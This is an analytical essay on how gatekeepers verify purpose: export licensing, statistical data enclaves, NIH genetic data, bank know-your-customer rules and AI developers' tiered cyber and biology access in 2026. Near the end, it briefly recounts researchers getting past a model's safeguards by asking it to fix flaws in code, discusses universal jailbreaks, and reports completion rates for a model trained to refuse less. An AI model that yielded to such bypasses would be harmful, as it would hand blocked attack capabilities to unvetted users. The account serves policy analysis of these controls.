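The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* explains how to follow its Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical characteristics, and then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. The exporter completes these first two steps without asking what the buyer wants the product for.

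The exporter then has to consider the end user and the end use. Controls based on these can apply even to goods that are not on the list, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*. For example, an exporter may not need a licence to send an ordinary pump to a brewery, but does need one if they know the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant.

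Exporters can't avoid this duty by choosing not to find out. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance tells exporters to look for red flags, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers or a buyer who declines routine installation and training. An exporter who notices a red flag must resolve it or hold the shipment and contact BIS. If there are no red flags, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. A false purpose that fits the buyer's business can therefore easily pass this first check.

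BIS also publishes lists of restricted parties. An exporter needs a licence to send specified items, in some cases almost anything, to a company on the Entity List. The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. A listing doesn't by itself stop a company from using a bank, but BIS (2024) recommends that banks give it heavy weight. Screening against lists takes little effort, and it works best against established companies and much less well against newly registered front companies.

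### One chip exporter's licence

Suppose a US company wants to sell 2,000 AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, to a cloud provider in China. The chips are on the Control List because of their performance, and the company needs a licence to send them to China. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming refusal for a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 and began deciding applications case by case. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

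The exporter checks the buyer, any middlemen and the freight company against the lists. It then collects a signed statement of what the chips are for and who will use them. For most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the buyer must also obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. Both documents are attestations, but the second comes from a government, which can be asked to account for what it signed.

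BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Their officials judge the purpose and may have intelligence about the buyer that the exporter lacks. They can also request a pre-licence check, in which a US official visits the buyer to see whether it exists and could plausibly use 2,000 chips. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, it is a red flag if a data centre can't show that it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

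If the agencies approve the sale, the licence specifies the parties, the goods and the permitted use, often with further conditions. The exporter ships the chips and keeps its records for five years. BIS may arrange a post-shipment verification, in which an official visits the site to confirm that the chips are there. In China, these visits need the government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days, and can move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days.

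Such a visit can't show what a cloud provider's chips are computing, or for whom, because the provider rents them to other people. This is presumably why BIS wants the buyer to screen its customers, but that leaves the most important check to the buyer. The chips can also be smuggled out after the inspector leaves.

If the stated purpose is false, the United States can punish the exporter more easily than the buyer. An exporter can receive a civil fine even if it acted in good faith, but a criminal conviction, which can bring up to 20 years in prison, requires wilfulness. For companies abroad, the main threat is being put on the Entity List, which matters much more to a large cloud provider than to a disposable front company.

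### Exports that take place in a conversation

Export law also covers knowledge. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip technology to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen, the regulations treat the conversation as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. Showing someone source code or a technical drawing can also count as one. The rule depends on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, but US permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. The regulations also generally exclude information that researchers publish or that arises during fundamental research, which covers much of what universities do.

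An employer sponsoring a foreign worker for certain skilled visas must first certify whether the worker will need an export licence for the technology involved. If so, it sends BIS the worker's background, a description of the job and the technology, and its plan for keeping the worker away from other controlled technology. Officials can verify the worker's nationality and career, but they have little direct evidence of what the worker will do with the knowledge. They use nationality as a rough substitute, as a US order of June 2026 did for foreign nationals' use of AI models. Relying on nationality burdens many harmless people and misses citizens who plan to sell the same technology.

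Once the worker has access, usually only the employer can monitor them, using access logs and locked rooms. The employer is liable if it releases technology without a required licence. BIS can revoke a licence, but the worker will still remember any designs they have already seen.

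## How research data centres and banks check purpose

Research data centres and banks deal with the same people for years, so they can keep checking after approving them. A data centre keeps the sensitive records on its own computers and inspects whatever a researcher wants to take out. A bank has to let money leave because customers open accounts to make payments. It compares those payments with the purpose the customer gave for the account.

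### The Five Safes

Statistical offices hold census forms, tax records and business surveys that people filled in on a promise of confidentiality. The Five Safes framework began in 2003 as a description of the secure laboratory where the UK's Office for National Statistics let researchers analyse such records. Data enclaves across the UK, known there as trusted research environments, have since adopted it, according to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) breaks the decision to grant access into five questions.

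| Part | Question | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Experts review the proposal |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Training |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person or company in the records? | Staff remove names and addresses |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Computers have no internet connection |
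| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about an individual? | Staff check every table before release |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and a data owner can make up for a weak control with a stronger one elsewhere. If anyone can download a file, nothing controls who uses it or for what project, so the data themselves must be harmless. But Desai and colleagues want each question answered separately. For example, the security of patient records doesn't affect whether a study of hospital deaths is a legitimate use of them. Ritchie and Tava, in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, would put the project first, because the other controls only carry out a decision that the use is worth the loss of privacy.

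Desai and colleagues disagree with how data owners often assess "safe people", which is by job title and publications, much as the signalling model would suggest. Data professionals in several countries told them that seniority is a very poor guide to trustworthiness and that senior people may even be less trustworthy. These are only opinions, but they fit the earlier point that a genuine record is better evidence of standing than of purpose.

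They also report that most misuse of research data by academics is accidental. The next most common kind comes from researchers who break rules they find inconvenient but don't want to identify anyone. Both kinds of researcher would have described their purpose truthfully on any form, so training and a tolerable place to work help more than stricter questions. However, this pattern is based on known breaches, so it leaves out anyone whose misuse went undetected.

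Threats of prosecution don't seem to help much. Desai and colleagues know of no national statistical office that has prosecuted a researcher for misusing data. Researchers take the threat of losing access to data or funding more seriously, presumably because they believe it could happen.

### Getting a project into a US research data centre

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, mostly on university campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes how an economist would apply to study, for example, how long workers' pay stays lower after a small factory closes.

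The economist drafts a proposal with help from the centre's administrator and submits it through a portal that serves 16 statistical agencies. At least two subject specialists read it, and other staff check policy, confidentiality and whether the data exist. The Bureau allows 12 weeks for its review. Other agencies may add their own reviews if the project uses their data. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* puts the expected approval time at 12 to 24 weeks, or longer in some cases.

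The purpose has to be statistical. The Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses, so the economist can't use the records to choose investments, and a tax inspector can't search them for evaders. The economist also has to show that public data would not answer the question, that the method is feasible and that the project benefits the Bureau in at least one of thirteen ways. Under NSF's *SAP Standard Review Criteria*, reviewers also consider whether the applicant has the skills to carry out the project.

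Like the FDA when it reviews drug protocols, the reviewers test whether the project makes sense, not whether the economist is sincere. But having to show a need for the confidential records makes lying harder, because an impostor must invent a question that only those records can answer and then defend it to specialists.

After approving the project, the Bureau investigates the economist, who provides fingerprints and a history of addresses, jobs and foreign travel, and then has an interview. Applicants of any nationality must have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months and belong to a US institution. Those who pass swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three or four months for this stage.

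The economist then works inside the centre, without a phone or the internet. Some experienced researchers can connect remotely for some projects, but newcomers have to start in the centre. Nobody may work on a project from overseas, and anyone who works abroad for three months loses their status until they return and reapply. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures DAP Handbook 2024* (2024) forbids researchers to discuss unreleased findings outside the secure facilities, even with approved colleagues.

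### Checking what leaves the enclave

Staff must review the economist's results, notes and computer programs before releasing them. The economist fills in a form that describes the output, the people or firms it covers and how it fits the approved proposal. The administrator checks it first, then a disclosure avoidance officer. The Bureau advises researchers to allow six weeks. Estimates from statistical models usually pass, but information about a particular person or business never does.

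The Bureau can use the form to check purpose a second time, with better evidence than it had at the start. If the economist promised a study of wages but asks to release a table of factories' profits, the Bureau can see the mismatch.

Output checkers also have to watch for splitting. If every figure must cover at least ten firms, the economist could request the total payroll of a county's 12 furniture makers ($60 million), and later the total for the 11 with fewer than 500 workers ($52 million). Both figures satisfy the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the largest firm pays $8 million. A checker therefore has to compare each request with earlier releases. This is probably one reason the Bureau discourages researchers from releasing intermediate results, which can restrict what they may release later.

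Desai and colleagues favour checkers who treat such limits as rules of thumb and can override them in either direction. Strict rules suit automatic systems, but they block harmless results and miss harmful ones that comply. Checkers with discretion need more skill, and researchers need training in what to submit. Desai and colleagues cite one such system that cost far less to run than comparable European ones.

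If the economist lied and plans to sell payroll figures to the factories' competitors, the proposal might well pass. Once inside the enclave, the economist could read confidential records and memorise a few numbers, but could not copy the file. An enclave therefore still limits the damage when the purpose check fails, though it protects less against someone who needs only one fact than against someone who needs a lot of data.

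This protection costs honest researchers money and slows their work. The centres charge access fees that vary by location, and a researcher who wants to link an outside dataset about individuals to the Bureau's records should expect to pay at least $25,000. Access also depends on whether agencies have the staff and are willing to review proposals. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) warned in June that the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new applications and paused its review of existing ones.

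### Genetic data under a signed agreement

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers download data from its genetic archive, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The consent of the volunteers who gave their DNA determines the permitted purposes. On a form called the *Data Submission Certification*, the institution supplying the data states whether each group of volunteers agreed to general research, health research or work on a particular disease. It can add conditions, such as non-profit use only.

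NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires the applicant to be a permanent employee with roughly the standing of a professor or senior researcher. Students can work on the data only under someone eligible. The applicant describes the project in one or two paragraphs, and an official who can legally bind the university co-signs the request. A Data Access Committee at NIH then checks the description against what the volunteers who supplied the data consented to. If the volunteers agreed only to diabetes research, the committee should reject a study of schizophrenia.

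A committee can make this comparison fairly reliably, because both the proposed use and the permitted uses are written down. But it can't tell whether the researcher's description of the proposed use is true. NIH has the university certify that it is, which makes the university a vouching institution as well as a party to the agreement. NIH also publishes the researcher's name and project description, so colleagues and volunteers can see what the researcher promised to do.

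Access lasts a year. The researcher agrees not to identify volunteers or share the data, and must submit a new request for any new use. NIH expects an annual progress report and notice of any violation within 24 hours. When access ends, the university destroys its copies, except for the encrypted minimum it may need to support published results.

NIH can't observe how researchers analyse the data, because the files are on the university's computers or a cloud service the university has hired. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that NIH learned of violations, including research outside the approved request, from progress reports, researchers' own admissions and whistleblowers. NIH did not proactively audit security measures such as encryption. Routine checks were therefore unlikely to catch a researcher who misused the data and kept quiet about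 it.

### Country bans and tighter security since 2025

GAO also reported warnings from US intelligence officials that foreign governments could exploit Americans' genetic data. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data (*Implementation Update*, 2025). An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that projects already under way in those countries also had to end (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The ban uses location as a rough substitute for purpose, much as the deemed-export rule uses nationality.

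In September NIH told its repositories to adopt common access procedures and security standards, in stages up to February 2026. These include logs, audits and better proof of users' identity. GAO now regards its recommendation on monitoring as implemented, although a repository's logs show only who downloaded a file, not what they did with it. Universities have also had to improve their own systems. One medical school paused access to dbGaP in October 2025 while it worked through 110 security controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025).

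In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would extend controlled access to more kinds of human data, including individual clinical trial results and brain scans that show the face. To count as controlled, a repository would at least have to review requests in advance, authenticate the requester, restrict sharing with the listed countries and meet a security standard. A site that only asks users to register and read some guidance would not qualify.

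AI has made it harder to define what counts as removing data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids users from sharing generative models trained on its controlled genetic data, or the models' parameters. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so someone who receives the model might be able to extract them.

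### A proposal for pathogen data

The records discussed so far are confidential because they describe people or companies. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose similar controls for data about viruses, arguing that such data could teach an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. They cite experiments with Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model did poorly on human viruses. Some of the paper's authors then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity.

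The proposal sorts data into five levels.

| Level | Example of the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and a record of the user's intent |
| 2 | Tests of which animals a virus can infect | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Tests of how human viruses spread or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use, with work in an enclave |
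| 4 | Data on variants that spread more easily or cause worse disease than known natural strains | Advance screening, with work in a more closely monitored enclave |

The gatekeeper would record a purpose from level 1 upwards but require approval only from level 3, where a false purpose could do more harm. As in the Census Bureau's enclave, researchers would bring their programs to the data and staff would check the output. That output may be an AI model, which is harder to check than a table of wages because nobody can read its billions of parameters and see what it has learned about viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data, though researchers could still use those models inside the enclave.

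A proposed Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules for all scientists, including those with private funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Supporters of the proposal want to avoid faults they see in NIH's system, whose committees can take months and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

The controls would cover only new data. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, Jaime Yassif argues that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research. Most of the data for future models doesn't exist yet, so controls could still matter. Yassif leaves open whether restricting data about human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their higher levels are based on the assumption that a model needs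 laboratory measurements to predict how a virus behaves, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

Delay is another concern. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that broadly supports the proposal, examines how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Somebody would still have to recognise the outbreak as significant, and in the first weeks scientists may need the data to do that.

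### What a bank asks before it opens an account

Know-your-customer rules follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist finance. FATF's Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence. A bank should

- identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources
- identify the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer
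- understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship
- keep checking that transactions fit what it knows about the customer.

A bank that can't complete the checks should turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting its suspicions.

Suppose two partners form a company to import furniture and apply to a US bank for an account. The bank collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number and checks that the company exists. A rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, also requires the bank to ask who owns at least 25% of the company and for the name of one person who runs it.

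The bank verifies the identities of the people a company names as its owners, but it can generally accept the company's attestation that they are the owners unless it has reason for doubt. Someone with a genuine passport who agrees to pose as the owner can therefore pass the identity check. Investigators have posed as customers to test how readily banks and company-formation firms overlook the real owner.

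An official register would give the bank something to compare with the company's answer. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to report their owners to FinCEN, which expected reports from about 32 million companies. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out owners who were US persons. Banks still had to ask companies about their owners, but a bank with doubts about the furniture company would have no federal record of its owners to consult.

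### How a bank uses the stated purpose

The bank also asks what the account is for. The partners might say that they expect to receive about $50,000 a month from shops and pay $40,000 to two suppliers in Vietnam. The bank uses the answer mainly as a baseline for judging later activity, whereas a drug regulator or export office would use it mainly to decide whether to approve the application. US rules describe the bank's aim as building a customer risk profile.

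Banks ask riskier customers more questions. FATF allows banks to infer the purpose of a low-risk account from its type, so someone who opens an account to receive a salary may never have to explain why. For a riskier customer, such as a foreign politician or a company with a needlessly complicated structure, the bank may ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval and review the account more often.

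The partners' statement has some value only because the bank later monitors their payments. If they plan to launder money, they can describe the real pattern of payments and invite questions immediately, or describe an innocent pattern and risk being caught when the payments don't match. They can also choose a cover business whose normal payments resemble the ones they want to hide, such as a restaurant that takes a lot of cash.

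### Comparing payments with the declared purpose

Four months later, the furniture company receives $300,000 from 30 people unknown to the bank and sends it the same day to an electronics dealer in a third country. The bank's monitoring software flags the payments, and an analyst compares them with the profile. The analyst may ask for invoices, since the company might have started selling televisions.

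US banks have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect a crime. The duty also applies if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. So a mismatch between behaviour and declared purpose can be enough without proof of an offence, whether the customer lied at the start or changed plans later.

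The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. It normally has 30 days to file after noticing the activity, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. By then the $300,000 may have passed through several other accounts. Filing a report doesn't oblige the bank to block a payment or close the account, and investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can also hold it and ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed, and the agency has seven working days to refuse.

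US banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives customers a reason to split a large deposit into smaller ones. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money is legitimate. A bank can add up deposits across its own branches, but if a customer spreads them over five banks, each bank sees only the deposits made there. US law allows banks to share information about suspected laundering with each other but doesn't require it, and they have no equivalent of the prescription database that pharmacists can check.

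## How AI developers check purpose in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest models as hosted services, so, like banks, they can ask customers about their purpose before giving them access and monitor their behaviour afterwards. Both companies rewrote their access rules several times in 2026, mostly for security work. In June the US government intervened, and for a few weeks it decided who could use the companies' newest models.

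### Access by invitation

Anthropic began with a list of invited organisations. In April, it launched Project Glasswing to give companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft its unreleased Claude Mythos model for defensive work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Google, which builds competing models, is also a partner. The programme started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

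Organisations chosen this way hardly need to explain their purpose. They have their own code to scan, which mostly settles whether they are authorised to do so, and they would be among the first to suffer from an attack. A dishonest employee or a stolen password could still lead to misuse, so new partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access.

The drawback is that Anthropic can't individually invite the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers it expects will need the most advanced tools. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations without an invitation spent the two months after the launch lobbying for one.

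### Anthropic's three tiers for applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to anyone with a paid account who does security work. It used to offer one level of reduced safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses.

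| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
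| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

To qualify for the top tier, a company has to show that it has authority to test systems such as power stations, and list the tasks that it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power station isn't enough. Some uses stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule against stated malicious intent presumably catches few people, since a user can leave the intent out.

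Suppose a firm of six penetration testers wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies from the firm's account and proves their identity with a physical passport or other photo ID, and perhaps a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its team does and how it will use Claude.

The firm then needs evidence that it is a real testing business. A better-known competitor could qualify with one item, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

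Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This fits the signalling model fairly well, because an honest firm already has most of the evidence, while a new front company would have to wait a year and find two certified testers. These checks wouldn't stop a real testing firm that takes on criminal work.

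An in-house red team must meet more requirements. It must prove that its employer has a security programme, for example with an ISO certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It must also name the team and its leader, provide evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The table sorts these items by the question they help to answer.

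| Item | What it tests | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | Identity | Document check |
| Company name, address and registration number | Identity | Details that a business register can confirm |
| Accreditation, certifications, CVE credit | Standing | Records held by third parties |
| ISO certificate or long-running bug bounty scheme | Standing | Auditors' documents or public records |
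| Redacted report or contract | Standing, with a hint of purpose | Mostly the applicant's own documents |
| Description of the security work | Purpose | The applicant's statement |
| Tasks that Red Team Access blocks (top tier) | Purpose | The applicant's statement, reviewed with the US government |
| Approval of each test in advance (in-house and government teams) | Authority | Attestation |
| Authority to test critical systems (top tier) | Authority | Evidence from the applicant, reviewed with the US government |
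| Secure logins, company devices, background checks | Whether outsiders or dishonest staff could misuse the account | Attestation, partly enforced by software |

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for an applicant's identity and standing. Its evidence of purpose is the applicant's own description and whatever it can infer from their line of work.

### Controls on approved accounts

The security controls in the last row guard against borrowed identity and insider help. Every organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and that it replaces its API keys (codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, limits outbound network traffic and runs background checks on staff.

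Anthropic's software can enforce some of these requirements, but the company relies on the customer's word for background checks. The developer console won't activate Defense Access for a group of users whose keys last longer than seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't allow such keys in that tier at all.

Software also partly enforces the caps of 75 and 25. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its users lose that access until the number comes down. An organisation can add only people from the team named in its application. Defense Access is looser, because approval for a company with a Team plan covers everybody on the plan, including people who have never done security work.

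Approval covers an organisation's own code, products and systems, along with independent bug bounty research, so our six testers still can't use Claude on a client's server. To do that, they need a second approval. They must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what the client receives, and a company officer must sign off. Anthropic approves the service as a whole, so the firm is still responsible for getting each client's permission.

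### Giving customers an answer without the model

Clients of a managed service of this kind receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that work similarly, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. A user who can receive only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less room to do so. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The scan doesn't give them access to Mythos 5 anywhere else.

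This resembles a data enclave and grants only what the stated purpose requires. Someone who had obtained another company's code could still use a list of its flaws, but would have to write the exploits elsewhere.

### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI admitted a broader group of users from early on. In April, when Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations, OpenAI added tiers to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme it had begun in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that users who completed more verification got access to more capabilities, and that those in the highest tier got a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The first organisations named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large banks and security companies. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing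 institutes in the United States and Britain.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last factor has little to do with the applicant's honesty and presumably favours well-known companies. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive models.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outer filters from the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse. Red needs separate approval and adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits.

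| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore makes almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself refuses nearly all of them. Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware. Checks on applicants matter much more for Red.

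OpenAI controls both levels through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes an account harder to steal but can't stop the owner from handing over the key.

Until the summer, OpenAI let companies use the models only internally. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the August changes let companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build them into products and managed services. These partners then have to check their own customers, much as BIS expects a foreign cloud provider to screen the people who rent its chips.

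On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also trained it to be more cautious about users' intent. This training should help stop an honest tester's AI agent from straying onto another company's server, but it will probably help less against somebody who lies about the scope.

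### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI's biology programmes are for institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected customers that already have a service agreement, which apply through their account representative. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls and at the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

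Institutions apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life science research. OpenAI's *Request access* says an institution must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health. It must also have procedures for reporting misconduct and limit access to people with a defined and approved need. The person who submits the form certifies the answers, then passes a government ID check and supplies basic business information.

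The institution vouches for its scientists, as universities do for researchers who request NIH's genetic data. OpenAI can confirm that the institution exists and ask about its controls, but the institution decides which scientists have a real need. No one owns a virus, so a biologist can't show an owner's permission, as a security tester can for a server. A biology gatekeeper therefore has to put more weight on the institution and on whether the project makes sense.

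In a third programme, OpenAI seeks out particular purposes. Rosalind Biodefense began on 29 May, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI sponsors access for vetted developers who build defences against pandemics, such as systems for early detection. One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Qualified teams from any country can apply. OpenAI is also extending GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public health missions, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

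A sponsored project has a defined product, so OpenAI can ask later whether the product exists. That is better evidence of purpose than a paragraph on a form, though a developer could still use the model for something else as well.

Anthropic keeps biology separate from its security programme. Approval for any of its three security tiers leaves the biology filters in place.

### The order of 12 June

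Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

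Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the order withheld nothing from an attacker who could switch to another model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but at least one outsider, former Facebook security head Alex Stamos, agreed. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry believed the order had a factual basis.

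Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and use the abilities they block. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that Anthropic had itself raised the alarm by describing Mythos in April as something close to a cyber weapon. Anthropic concedes part of the officials' case, since it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Such a jailbreak would give the public much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5's vetted users. But the Amazon method was far narrower, so it was weak evidence that anyone had found one.

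The order also used nationality as a proxy for purpose, as the deemed-export rule does. As written, it would have cut off a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned AI companies and their customers that they might now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

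### Lists of approved customers

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the two weeks of work as keeping America ahead in AI while protecting its security.

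The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making it the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" without any law, process or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

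An approved list can be a sensible emergency measure, because officials may have intelligence about customers that a developer lacks. But a list of 20 names will leave out nearly every legitimate user. A company that wants a chip export licence can read the rules and apply, whereas a security team that wanted GPT-5.6 Sol in June had no comparable procedure.

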